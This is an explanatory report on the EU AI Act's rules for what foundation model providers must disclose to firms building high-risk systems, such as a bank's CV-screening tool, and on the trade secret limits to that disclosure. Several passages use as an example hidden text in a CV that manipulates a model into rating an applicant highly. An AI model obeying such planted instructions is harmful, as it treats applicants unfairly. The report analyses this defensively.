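# Confidential disclosure from foundation model providers to firms that use their models in high-risk settings

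## Model providers, downstream firms and the secrets between them

A foundation model is a large AI model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. EU law calls it a general-purpose AI model. A model provider is a company that develops a foundation model and offers it to others, as OpenAI does with its GPT models. Many AI products are now built on foundation models, including some for uses the law treats as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and medical devices, where a bad output can deprive someone of a job or a loan or harm their health.

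A firm that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU will have to show that the system is accurate, robust and safe enough for its purpose. Much of the evidence is held by the model provider, whose staff know what data went into the model, how they tested it and where it fails. The provider usually has commercial reasons, and sometimes security reasons, to keep this information secret. A disclosure channel is a standing arrangement that sets out who learns what about a model and how that information is protected. How such a channel should work for foundation models is still unsettled, and the main disagreement is about who should receive the information.

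### The chain from model to user

Under the EU's AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, a firm's duties depend on its place in the supply chain. Article 3 defines the roles, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces that article in full. A system provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the finished system in its own work. The Act uses "provider" for both the firm behind the model and the firm behind the system, which often causes confusion. "Downstream firm" here means either a system provider or a deployer, where the difference does not matter.

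A software firm that builds a foundation model into a tool for screening job applicants is a system provider, and the employer who buys the tool is a deployer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives parallel examples of a medical device company that embeds a diagnostic model in a decision-support tool, a hospital that deploys a diagnostic tool and a bank that uses AI for credit scoring. It also adds the role of fine-tuner, who trains an existing model further on specialist data and may become the provider of a new model by doing so. One large company can fill all these roles at once.

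A deployer becomes a system provider, sometimes unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer who starts ranking applicants with a general-purpose chatbot has probably become a provider.

Cloud companies often act as intermediaries between model developers and system providers. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) points to Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Foundry, which host models from many developers and sell access to them. The system provider then has a contract with the host and perhaps none with the company that trained the model. A finished product can also separate the two. Microsoft sells Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's GPT, so a firm that builds a high-risk system on Copilot is two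 steps removed from OpenAI. Disclosure is harder still when a system combines several AI agents, each running on its own model and calling outside web services. The system provider may be unable to name all of its suppliers, and some suppliers will not know that their service is part of a hiring tool.

### What model providers keep to themselves

A trade secret is information that is not generally known, that has value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The holder has no claim against a rival who works out the same thing independently, and the protection ends once the information is public. A model provider deciding whether to disclose a secret therefore has to weigh the risk of losing that protection permanently.

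Schnurr's list of sensitive information includes source code, internal documents and the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves). It also includes less obvious items, such as data sourcing and internal procedures. These can be highly sensitive, presumably because a competitor who knew which data a developer used, and how, could avoid much expensive trial and error. Suppliers may also regard performance figures as sensitive, since disclosure could affect competition. Internal test results are the clearest example because they record where a product does badly, which is useful to a rival's sales team.

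For known weaknesses, by contrast, the worry is mostly about attackers, who could exploit a list of vulnerabilities, and only partly about competitors. This affects the choice of channel. A non-disclosure agreement lets the model provider sue a customer that passes test results to a competitor, but it helps much less once a working method of attack has leaked, whoever was at fault.

This is a problem because downstream firms need the information. Schnurr writes that for a system provider to meet the Act's accuracy and security requirements, suppliers may need to share details such as average performance, the conditions under which performance drops, the test procedures and possible vulnerabilities. Much of this is information that suppliers would rather not share.

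### What EU law obliges suppliers to hand over

Article 53(1)(b) sets out the model provider's basic duty. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model provider must draw up information and documentation, keep it up to date, and make it available to system providers who intend to integrate the model. This model documentation must give system providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. It must also contain at least the short list of items in Annex XII. All of this is subject to the protection of trade secrets.

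The same article also requires the model provider to keep a separate technical file, covering the training and testing process and the results of evaluation, which the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can see on request. The provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Act therefore already distinguishes between what the public, system providers and the authorities receive.

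This scheme leaves out deployers. Article 53(1)(b) benefits "providers of AI systems", and a hospital that buys a finished diagnostic tool is not one. Apart from whatever the model provider publishes for everyone, the hospital learns about the model only through the instructions for use, which the system provider must write for deployers and which describe the system as a whole. The model provider decides what goes into the model documentation. The system provider then reads it, does its own risk assessment, and decides what the hospital needs to know. The hospital has to operate and monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, yet it has no way to notice if the model provider left something out.

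Article 25 is about cooperation between firms, and EU legislators rewrote parts of it in July 2026. Article 25(2) applies when a new firm becomes the system provider in one of the ways described above, by rebranding, modifying or repurposing a system. The original system provider then drops out of that role for the system in question, but it must cooperate closely with its successor. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, spells out what this includes where relevant:

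- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system meets the duties of a high-risk provider
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The original provider can escape the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

Article 25(4) covers the more ordinary case, in which a system provider buys a component from another firm. The two firms must specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system provider needs to "fully comply" with the Act. Since July the list of things supplied has expressly included an "AI model". This looks more like a clarification than a new duty, because Schnurr had already read the older word "components" as covering models in June. But it rules out the argument, which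 a reluctant model provider might have made, that the article does not cover models.

The concrete list, which includes failure modes and access for testing, is in Article 25(2), which binds the original provider of a *system*. OpenAI would fall under it for ChatGPT if a customer turned ChatGPT into a hiring tool. A company that only supplies a model falls under Article 25(4), which contains no list and leaves the details to negotiation. System providers will no doubt cite the Article 25(2) list as a benchmark in those negotiations, but they cannot insist on the items in it. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, suggests that there is much to negotiate, including documents, tests, logs, the right to audit the supplier, security, the handling of model updates, and help when something goes wrong or a regulator asks questions. The AI Office may publish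 voluntary template terms for such contracts.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b), unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Article 25(4) also has an open-source exemption, but it expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. On paper, a developer exempt from the documentation duty may therefore still need a written agreement. It is hard to see how that would work with a firm that simply downloaded the weights.

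Cloud hosting raises a similar difficulty, because Article 25(4) assumes two parties who can sign an agreement. Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, so that the system provider asks the host and the host asks the model provider. He would also limit the duty to suppliers who have a direct contract with the system provider concerning the high-risk system. This is practical and spares system providers from chasing suppliers they have never dealt with. But it places the legal duty on the host, which may not have the information, and leaves the model provider, which does, with no duty to the system provider under Article 25(4). Schnurr concedes that the host's claim on the model provider would depend on the contract between them, and he wants further guidance on this. The documentation duty in Article 53(1)(b) does not, on its wording, depend on a contract, so a system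 provider who uses a model through a cloud host should at least be able to get that documentation.

### When the duties start

The duties on models and the duties on high-risk systems apply from different dates. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the transitional rule for older models comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated law.

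| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including Article 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

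The last two dates are new. High-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That regulation, which also made the changes to Article 25, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

Legislators postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25. As of December 2026, a system provider can therefore expect model documentation under Article 53, at least for newer models, but does not yet have a right to the cooperation required by Article 25. Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin get a further grace period. The seller can keep supplying the same type and model of system without new obligations as long as its design stays unchanged, but a significant design change triggers the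 full set of duties. Recital 39, which explains this rule, does not address what happens when the design stays the same but the underlying foundation model changes.

### Who gets to know

The Act requires model providers to share some information with downstream firms, but it leaves fairly open how they can meet those firms' needs without giving up their secrets. Schnurr's paper is most useful on this question. He distinguishes three modes of sharing and proposes choosing between them according to how sensitive the information is.

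Public disclosure suits general facts, such as what a model is for and roughly how it works. It takes little work because the supplier writes the text only once, but the text must state which version of the model it covers. Bilateral exchange, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, suits performance figures, test procedures and anything specific to one customer's application. For the most sensitive material, including internal procedures, data sourcing and security vulnerabilities, Schnurr suggests disclosure to a regulator or a trusted third party, who would examine it without passing it on to the customer.

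This last mode fits the law least well. Under Article 25(4), the supplier owes its duty to the system provider, and Schnurr accepts that the paragraph gives no independent legal basis for sending the information elsewhere. A contract could bring in a trusted third party, since that party's assurance would still reach the system provider. Sending the information to a regulator instead changes who is owed the duty, and Schnurr thinks official guidance would have to specify when this counts as compliance.

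CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Microsoft has a stake in the subject because it hosts other companies' models and builds on them. The three modes seem fairly neutral, but the proposal to limit Article 25(4) to direct contracts would reduce the burden on suppliers, so the members' backing is relevant when assessing it.

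The most sensitive facts are often the ones a downstream firm most needs, so sorting information by sensitivity does not settle who should receive it. Suppose a model provider knows that a line of hidden text in a CV makes its model rate the applicant highly. A firm selling a hiring tool built on that model would want to know about this failure mode before its first sale, but a dishonest applicant could exploit it. The model provider could publish the information so that everybody can defend against it, tell the firm under contract, tell only a regulator or a neutral examiner, or tell nobody and rely on tests of the finished system. Schnurr allows that a system provider can in principle measure performance without the model provider's help, but warns that some vulnerabilities might stay hidden even then.

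## What a high-risk deployer needs to know and what it is told now

Suppose a bank builds software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The software uses a closed language model, which customers can access only through the provider's servers and whose weights and training data are secret. Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, so if the bank launches the tool after the December 2027 start date, it will have to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through this case with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Six of the fifteen authors work at the bank, and the rest are researchers at three universities in Pisa.

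### The CV-screening tool

The tool they describe has five stages. It extracts facts such as degrees and past jobs from CVs and job descriptions in varied layouts, converts these facts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores how well each applicant matches the job, and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. A recruiter then makes the decision. The language model can handle the first three stages, and the bank uses it without training it further. In some recent systems, a single request to the model covers both extraction and scoring, which is convenient but makes the system considerably harder to assess.

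The bank builds the tool, so it is the system provider. Punzi and colleagues treat its human resources department as the deployer, though the bank probably fills both roles in law. Recruiters have to oversee the tool, and a rejected applicant may ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the Act. Anything the model provider withholds from the bank's developers therefore limits what a recruiter can tell the applicant.

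### Turning the law into questions

The researchers worked with the bank's software developers and compliance staff. They started from Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements for high-risk systems, and Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation must cover. They broke these down into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 questions to guide the assessment. The developers answer with evidence such as test results and risk analyses, which the compliance team uses to judge whether the tool satisfies each item.

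The bank can answer many of the questions alone. One question is which features of a CV the developers assume will predict job performance. The developers can test the model by deleting parts of a CV and seeing how the score changes. Another question is whether they can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that a third party performs. With a closed model they cannot. The main evidence Punzi and colleagues suggest using from the supplier is the model card, a short description of the model.

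The worked example in Punzi and colleagues' paper marks some kinds of evidence as specific to open models. This is clearly right for explanations that draw on a model's internal workings. It looks too strict for other kinds of evidence, such as periodic benchmark tests and checks after a model change, because a bank can do both with a closed model by sending it the same CVs again and comparing the scores.

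Punzi and colleagues conclude that Annex XII requires model providers to give downstream firms only high-level information, while the fuller account of training and design choices, in Annex XI, goes to the authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers largely keeps this split. Trade secret protection can further reduce what downstream firms receive. Punzi and colleagues think that access to Annex XI detail would help, and that written agreements under Article 25(4) could close some of the gap. They also want model providers to tell customers clearly whether, and under what conditions, a model is suitable for high-risk use.

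The study is more useful as a list of questions than as a measurement of the gap. It involved one bank and an abstract system, and it leaves testing the toolkit with users, including any quantitative evaluation, to later work. It does not count how many of the 488 questions a bank could not answer with a closed model. Its gap analysis is based on reading legal texts, so it does not show what happens when a bank asks a model provider for information. The study also acknowledges that job applicants and civil society groups did not take part.

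### The minimum list and the form

The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* is short. The first half is a general description of the model:

- its intended tasks and the types of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- its architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it)
- the inputs and outputs it handles, and how it works with other software and hardware

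The second half of the list covers the technical means of integration, the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, provenance and how the provider curated it. A software developer needs most of this to connect the model to a product. Nothing on the list concerns how well the model performs or when it fails.

But Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires documentation that lets system providers understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Punzi and colleagues give this broader duty little weight. How much it adds depends on how model providers interpret it, and the code of practice is the best available guide to their interpretation.

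The code appeared in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta is not listed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) is the relevant one here, and it includes a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes on the form show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms.

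The form has 36 named items. Twenty go to downstream firms in some version, and three of those, on integration and the required hardware and software, go to nobody else. The other sixteen are for the authorities only:

- five on data: how the provider obtained and selected it, how much there is, its scope and main characteristics, checks for unsuitable sources, and measures to detect bias
- two on training: its main steps, and the reasons for key design choices
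- two on the model itself: its design specifications, and proof that it is authentic
- seven on training time, computing power and energy use, including how the provider measured them

A bank screening CVs can do without the last seven items, so the count of sixteen somewhat overstates what it is missing. The items on data and training matter more. Downstream firms may also get a vaguer version of the items they do receive. Annex XII mentions the number of parameters, but under the form downstream firms get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion, and only the AI Office gets the actual figure.

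The more serious problem for the bank is that the form has no item for test results, known limitations, failure modes or incidents, whoever the recipient is. The omission of test results is odd, because Article 53 expressly includes evaluation results in the file that the authorities can request. Punzi and colleagues say the form records "known limitations", which seems to be a mistake. A separate chapter of the code covers additional documentation for models that pose systemic risk.

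Under this split, a national authority checking whether the CV tool complies can ask the AI Office to obtain the model provider's account of its measures against bias in the training data, if the authority strictly needs it for the check. But the bank, which has to defend the tool to that authority, does not get this account through the form.

The bank can still ask for more information. Signatories of the code promise to provide it when a downstream firm needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, and they must normally reply within 14 days. Punzi and colleagues do not discuss this promise, which probably makes the gap smaller than they suggest, at least on paper. But the promise is subject to trade secret protection, and it does not cover model providers that have not signed the code.

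The code's 14-day promise also relies on the bank knowing what to ask for, because it covers only information that the bank requests. Schnurr calls this "pull" and distinguishes it from "push", where the supplier sends information unprompted. He recommends push where the customer may not know that the information exists. A newly discovered failure mode is an obvious case.

### Risk management and data governance

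In the June paper discussed earlier, Schnurr lists what suppliers may need to share for each of the main high-risk duties. He offers the lists as initial proposals, and their exact scope is still open. Comparing them with Annex XII shows fairly precisely what information the bank would lack.

Article 9 requires a documented process for finding and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. For the CV tool, the main risks are discrimination and the unfair exclusion of good candidates. The toolkit includes a question about risks from the outside model, including its biases and updates that the bank does not control. For this duty, Schnurr lists the model's intended purpose, the risks the supplier has identified, the measures it took against them, and the scope of its testing.

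Annex XII covers the first entry and none of the others. The bank should learn from the acceptable use policy and the list of suitable systems whether the model provider allows its model to be part of a hiring tool. It will not learn from the same document whether the provider's staff tested if the model marks down CVs with career breaks, or what they found. The bank can run such a test itself, but it may not think of every test the provider has already done.

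It is less clear what the bank must show about data governance under Article 10. Punzi and colleagues assume that the bank does not train the model, so they ask whether the sample of CVs it uses for testing resembles the expected applicants, who labelled the sample, and whether it is large enough to compare groups. On this reading, the bank does most of the work, since it has the CVs. Schnurr would also have a supplier that has trained a model describe the training, validation and test data, including quality checks, known gaps and the results of any bias assessments.

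The difference matters because the bank has no access to the training data. If Punzi and colleagues are right about the scope of Article 10, the lack of information about that data is mostly a problem for risk management. On Schnurr's approach, it also affects the bank's data governance. Because the model also prepares data by extracting facts from CVs, even the toolkit includes one question that concerns the model provider: what documentation has the bank obtained on how the model transforms that data? Annex XII does not require such documentation.

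Annex XII requires only broad information about data. On the form, the provider ticks boxes for the type of data, such as text or images, and for its origin, such as web crawling, user data or private datasets from third parties. It also describes how it cleaned and processed the data, in a recommended 300 words. An Italian bank would presumably like to know how much Italian text the model learned from, and whether that text included many CVs. The form covers language, geography and subject area under "scope and main characteristics", which is one of the sixteen items for the authorities only.

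The public summary of training content, which Article 53 also requires, may not help much. *Ministral 3 8B* (2026), Mistral AI's summary for one of its smaller models, lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text data. Mistral describes the data as large-scale and multilingual, with "highly general content" from public datasets and user data, plus specialised technical material. A bank could not use that description to predict how the model would treat an applicant from Naples.

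### Accuracy, robustness and security

Article 15 requires the tool to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The bank's technical documentation must state the tool's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the bank will use it. The tool must also cope with errors and faults, and resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate it, such as hidden instructions in a CV.

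Annex XII falls furthest short on this duty, for which Schnurr's list is longest. Besides the performance figures, test procedures and vulnerabilities mentioned in the previous section, the list includes changes in performance over time, possible errors and faults, and patches. None of these appears in Annex XII or on the form.

The bank can, and arguably should, measure the tool's accuracy on its own applicants, since the model provider's averages come from other tasks and other people. But the provider's test results can help explain poor accuracy. If the tool scores applicants with foreign degrees erratically, the cause might be the wording of the bank's requests, an error in reading the CV, or a known weakness of the model in handling foreign qualifications. Without the provider's results, the bank may spend weeks investigating the first two possibilities.

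The toolkit has a question about failures that start with a supplier, such as an outage or an unannounced change in the model's behaviour. A bank can prepare for these with version control, a fallback procedure and monitoring for unusual scores. None of this requires confidential information from the model provider, although advance notice of a change would make it easier.

### Logs, monitoring and incidents

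High-risk systems must record events automatically so that the bank can later trace what happened. For the CV tool, this means recording at least which CV went in, what the model returned and which version produced the score. The bank must keep the logs that are under its control. When its software sends requests to a model on the provider's servers through an API, the bank can log the requests and replies but usually cannot see the provider's logs. Schnurr suggests that suppliers should say whether such logs exist and share relevant ones when the bank suspects a risk. Annex XII does not mention logs.

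This gap is less serious in law than in practice, because the bank has to keep only the logs under its control. But if two identical CVs receive different scores a week apart, the bank may need records on the model provider's servers to explain why.

After launch, Article 72 requires the bank to monitor how the tool performs and to correct problems. Schnurr's list of information for this duty includes changes of purpose, newly identified risks, security weaknesses and patches. Signatories to the code promise to keep their documentation up to date, including for new model versions, and to keep old copies for ten years. The old copies should help an investigator find out what the provider had written about the model when the bank rejected someone. The documentation is less useful for finding new weaknesses, because the form has no place to record them.

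Article 73 requires the bank to report a serious incident to the national authority and investigate it. As Schnurr points out, other firms in the supply chain have no equivalent duty to help, so any right the bank has to the model provider's help must come from Article 25(4). Perhaps the most valuable entry on his list is information about incidents at other firms that use the same model. If a recruitment agency finds that the model consistently rejects applicants over 50, the bank needs to know, but it would ordinarily hear only from the model provider or the press. Schnurr also suggests a shared industry database of incidents, as exists in aviation.

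The information shortage could worsen if the tool became an AI agent that, for example, searched the web for each applicant before scoring them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents widen existing gaps between what model providers, system providers and deployers know.

### What customers have received so far

The documentation duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the large providers have set up ways to meet it, though some leave more work to the customer than others. OpenAI's customers request model documentation through an online form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, which also takes copyright complaints. Google has a contact page, *EU AI Act Model Documentation Point Of Contact*, for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream firms. Mistral posts its documentation openly. Its *Models* page lists its model families, and the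 entry for *Mistral Large 3.0*, released in December 2025, has a downloadable file.

The request forms are only partly consistent with the code. According to the notes on the Model Documentation Form, providers should proactively make the items for downstream firms available. Yet the code also directs signatories to publish contact details so that those firms can request access. OpenAI and Google can cite the second provision, and the extra step is small for a bank. It also lets the provider see who is asking, which may suit a company that wants to control where its documentation goes.

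Providers also offer material beyond the form. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* mentions safety information, usage policies and system cards, which are public reports on a model's safety tests and risks. A system card may contain some of the test results and limitations that the form leaves out, though the provider chooses which tests to report. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes guidance to help customers judge whether its Nova 2 Lite model suits a particular use by considering what errors could occur and how much each would matter. One of its worked examples is writing product descriptions for an online catalogue, which a bank would have to adapt considerably for hiring.

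A bank that rents a model from a cloud host may get less help. The German host IONOS offers openly released models from other developers and links to their model cards. But on its *European Union AI Act* page, IONOS states that it does not verify or guarantee the completeness of the developers' Article 53 documentation. It does publish its own benchmark results for models it has modified. IONOS also says it will add an invisible watermark to most generated text from 1 December 2026, and it warns that marked outputs may differ slightly from those of the same model run elsewhere. Even complete test results from the developer might therefore not exactly reflect what the bank's tool produces.

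There is very little evidence on how well these arrangements work for customers. Schnurr writes that downstream firms are already asking suppliers for clarity about their high-risk duties, but he gives no sample size and names no firms. Punzi and colleagues mention that a Luxembourg investment fund association has raised similar concerns, and their own work involved a single bank. No published survey or interview study seems to record what a sample of system providers requested and what they received. The size of the gap in practice is therefore uncertain, as is whether model providers answer specific questions in detail or send every customer the same file.

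The table shows the bank's position under Annex XII and the form. "On request" refers to the code's promise to respond within 14 days, which applies only to signatories and is subject to trade secret protection. The bank could also ask for items marked "authorities only" under the same promise. Some providers voluntarily publish parts of the missing information.

| What the bank needs to know | Needed for | Supplied now? |
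|---|---|---|
| Intended and permitted uses | Risk management | Yes |
| Risks the model provider found, and its measures against them | Risk management | On request |
| Types and origins of training data, and how the provider cleaned it | Data governance | Yes, in general terms |
| Languages, regions and subjects in the training data | Data governance | Authorities only |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Data governance | Authorities only |
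| Results of bias tests on the model | Risk management, accuracy | On request |
| Average performance and test methods | Accuracy | On request |
| Conditions that make performance worse | Robustness | On request |
| Vulnerabilities and safeguards | Cybersecurity | On request |
| Logs on the model provider's servers | Logging, investigations | No, unless the contract provides for it |
| New versions of the model | Monitoring | Yes, through updated documentation |
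| Newly discovered weaknesses | Monitoring | On request, if the bank knows to ask |
| Incidents at other firms using the model | Incident reporting | No, unless the contract provides for it |

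## The case for publishing, and how much of the information is really secret

The simplest option is for a model provider to put its full model documentation, including test results and known limitations, on a public web page. Any firm that needed the information could then read it.

A provider that publishes the information writes it once for every customer. Publication also informs firms that the Act's channels don't reach, such as a hospital that buys a finished diagnostic tool, and readers don't have to know in advance what to ask for.

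Small firms gain the most from public documentation, because they can read the same documents as large customers without having to negotiate for them. A large bank can press a supplier for extra tests and threaten to take its business elsewhere, but a recruitment agency with ten staff gets the standard terms. EU legislators recognised this problem in the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data from connected products such as cars and machines. Recital 58 warns that weaker firms may have "no choice but to accept take-it-or-leave-it contractual terms".

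Publication also lets outsiders check the provider's work, which is probably the best argument for it. University researchers can rerun a published test and report if the result does not replicate, and competitors have a strong incentive to do the same. A bank that receives the same result under a non-disclosure agreement can also rerun the test, but it cannot easily discuss what it finds with other banks.

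Apart from the loss of secrecy, the main drawback of publishing is that public documents tend to be bland. A provider that expects journalists, rivals and claimants' lawyers to read every line has good reason to say little about its model's weaknesses.

### What companies publish now

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the best measure of current practice, an index now in its third edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the model's inputs, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release.

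The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their main model. The team compiled reports on six others from public sources, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, followed by two smaller developers that sell to businesses, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI were last with 14 each.

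The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* is right about the direction, but the size of the fall is misleading because Wan and colleagues replaced or revised most of the indicators and made some of them stricter. Only nine are unchanged, and 55 are completely new. Still, companies cooperated less, and the share of those contacted that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some of the decline in disclosure is also real. AI21 Labs, for example, published figures on its computing and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025.

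The totals include many things a bank can do without, such as water use and organisation charts. Some of the individual items are more informative:

| Information | Companies publishing it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| List of risks considered during development | 9 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
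| Evidence of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Sources of licensed training data | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Companies publish how capable their models are far more readily than how risky they are. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits. Even the capability results are hard to check, because a model trained on the test questions will score too high, and no company adequately reports this overlap. None of the 100 indicators specifically measures how performance differs between groups of people, which a bank using a model to screen job applicants would want to know first.

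IBM's score is evidence against the claim that a company cannot publish this kind of information and stay in business. IBM earned every point for data, computing and training methods, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, which is low by the standards of the leading developers, so it has less to lose from imitation. The researchers also generally award a point when a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that it published 95% of the information they sought.

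The index has two other limits. It counts only public information, so what a company tells its customers in private does not raise its score. It also covers models from the first half of 2025, before the Act's duties on model providers began. Wan and colleagues expect the Act to improve disclosure, particularly about training data. The code of practice also encourages signatories to consider publishing their model documentation, in whole or in part.

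### Which items are really secret

Model providers say that much of the rest has to stay secret. The three-part definition given earlier comes from the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016. Under that definition, secrecy is judged by what is known among people who normally deal with that kind of information, which here means AI developers rather than the public. A combination of known parts can also qualify, if its "precise configuration and assembly" is secret.

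Margoni and King (2026) also note in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that national courts in the EU routinely reject vague claims, such as that "all company information" is a trade secret. If courts treat AI companies the same way, a provider will have to justify secrecy for each item in its documentation rather than for the documentation as a whole. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, has not yet ruled on how the test applies to model documentation, so what follows is a judgement about how it would probably apply.

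The claim to secrecy is mostly weak for training data sources. Margoni and King, law researchers at KU Leuven, point out that large training sets draw heavily on public collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone in the field can use. They accept that specialised private datasets, such as annotated medical images or logs of user behaviour, may qualify. Their argument is convincing for the names of public sources but less so for the mixture. Since the definition covers configurations, the share that a developer takes from each source could be secret even if every source is public.

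Developers do seem to guard the mixture closely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, even though the developers had given away the models. Competition may not be the only reason, since Wan and colleagues also blame copyright litigation, which cost Anthropic $1.5 billion in a settlement. But the bank needs to know what the data covers, not the recipe. Even where a secrecy claim succeeds, Margoni and King would require developers to disclose at least dataset categories, sources, time periods and language coverage.

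Training methods have the best claim to secrecy. The rules for choosing and filtering data, the order of training stages and the settings for each are expensive to discover and useful to a competitor, and companies can keep them within a small team. Margoni and King also think that selection rules are more likely to qualify as secrets than the datasets they produce. Supporters of publication can concede this point without giving up much, because a bank does not need most of these details.

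Evaluation results are harder to classify. A poor result that nobody outside the company has seen is not generally known, and the company can restrict access to it. Its commercial value is doubtful, since a rival cannot build a better model from another company's bad score. But recital 14 of the directive also counts harm to the holder's business interests, so a trade secret claim could succeed. The claim is weakest for public benchmarks, because anyone with access to the model can run the same test and get roughly the same score. It is stronger for a private set of test questions, which costs money to write and loses its value once the questions end up in training data. The provider can keep the questions secret and still publish the score, with a description of what the test covers.

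The case for secrecy is weaker still for performance by subgroup. If a model gives lower ratings to CVs with foreign names, a customer can discover this by rerunning the CVs with different names. The result contains almost no know-how, although the provider's method for reducing the difference might. Publication could hurt sales or lead to legal claims, but mainly because customers and applicants have good reason to care about such differences.

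Whether to publish a known failure mode depends on whom the information would help. If a model confuses employment dates in long CVs, the problem is like any other poor test result, and publishing it helps honest users work around it. But publishing the line of hidden text from the earlier example would help dishonest applicants use it.

Working attacks like this one fit trade secret law badly, since competitors gain little from them. But a leaked attack harms the bank and its honest applicants as well as the model provider, whereas the loss from a leaked training method falls mainly on the provider, which can choose to accept that risk. A security weakness might therefore fail the legal test for a trade secret even though nobody should publish it yet. The danger mostly passes once the provider has fixed the weakness, while a training method can stay valuable for years.

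On this analysis, the strongest claims to commercial secrecy mostly do not cover the information a bank needs most. The main exception is working attacks, though the reason for withholding those is safety.

### How far the law allows a provider to withhold

The AI Act does not require model providers to publish their model documentation, so the legal question is what they can withhold from system providers. In the text of Article 53(1)(b) on the European Commission's website, the reservation for trade secrets comes before both the duty to explain the model's capabilities and limitations and the minimum list in Annex XII, so it appears to qualify both. But the same sentence requires documentation that enables system providers to comply with the Act, and a model provider that used the reservation to leave out all limitations would defeat that purpose. The more sensible reading is that a model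 provider can give less detail but must still give system providers enough to comply.

Article 53(7) supports this reading. It requires information obtained under Article 53, "including trade secrets", to be kept confidential in accordance with Article 78. The drafters evidently expected providers to share some trade secrets. Margoni and King take the paragraph to mean that sharing with downstream firms must not compromise trade secrets, which goes further than its wording.

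Article 25 is more puzzling, because paragraph 5 protects trade secrets only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3. Paragraph 2 requires the original provider of a system to help a firm that has turned it into a high-risk one, so the protection makes sense there. But paragraph 3, on manufacturers that sell AI safety components in their products, requires no disclosure. Paragraph 5 does not mention paragraph 4, which covers the written agreement between a supplier and a system provider.

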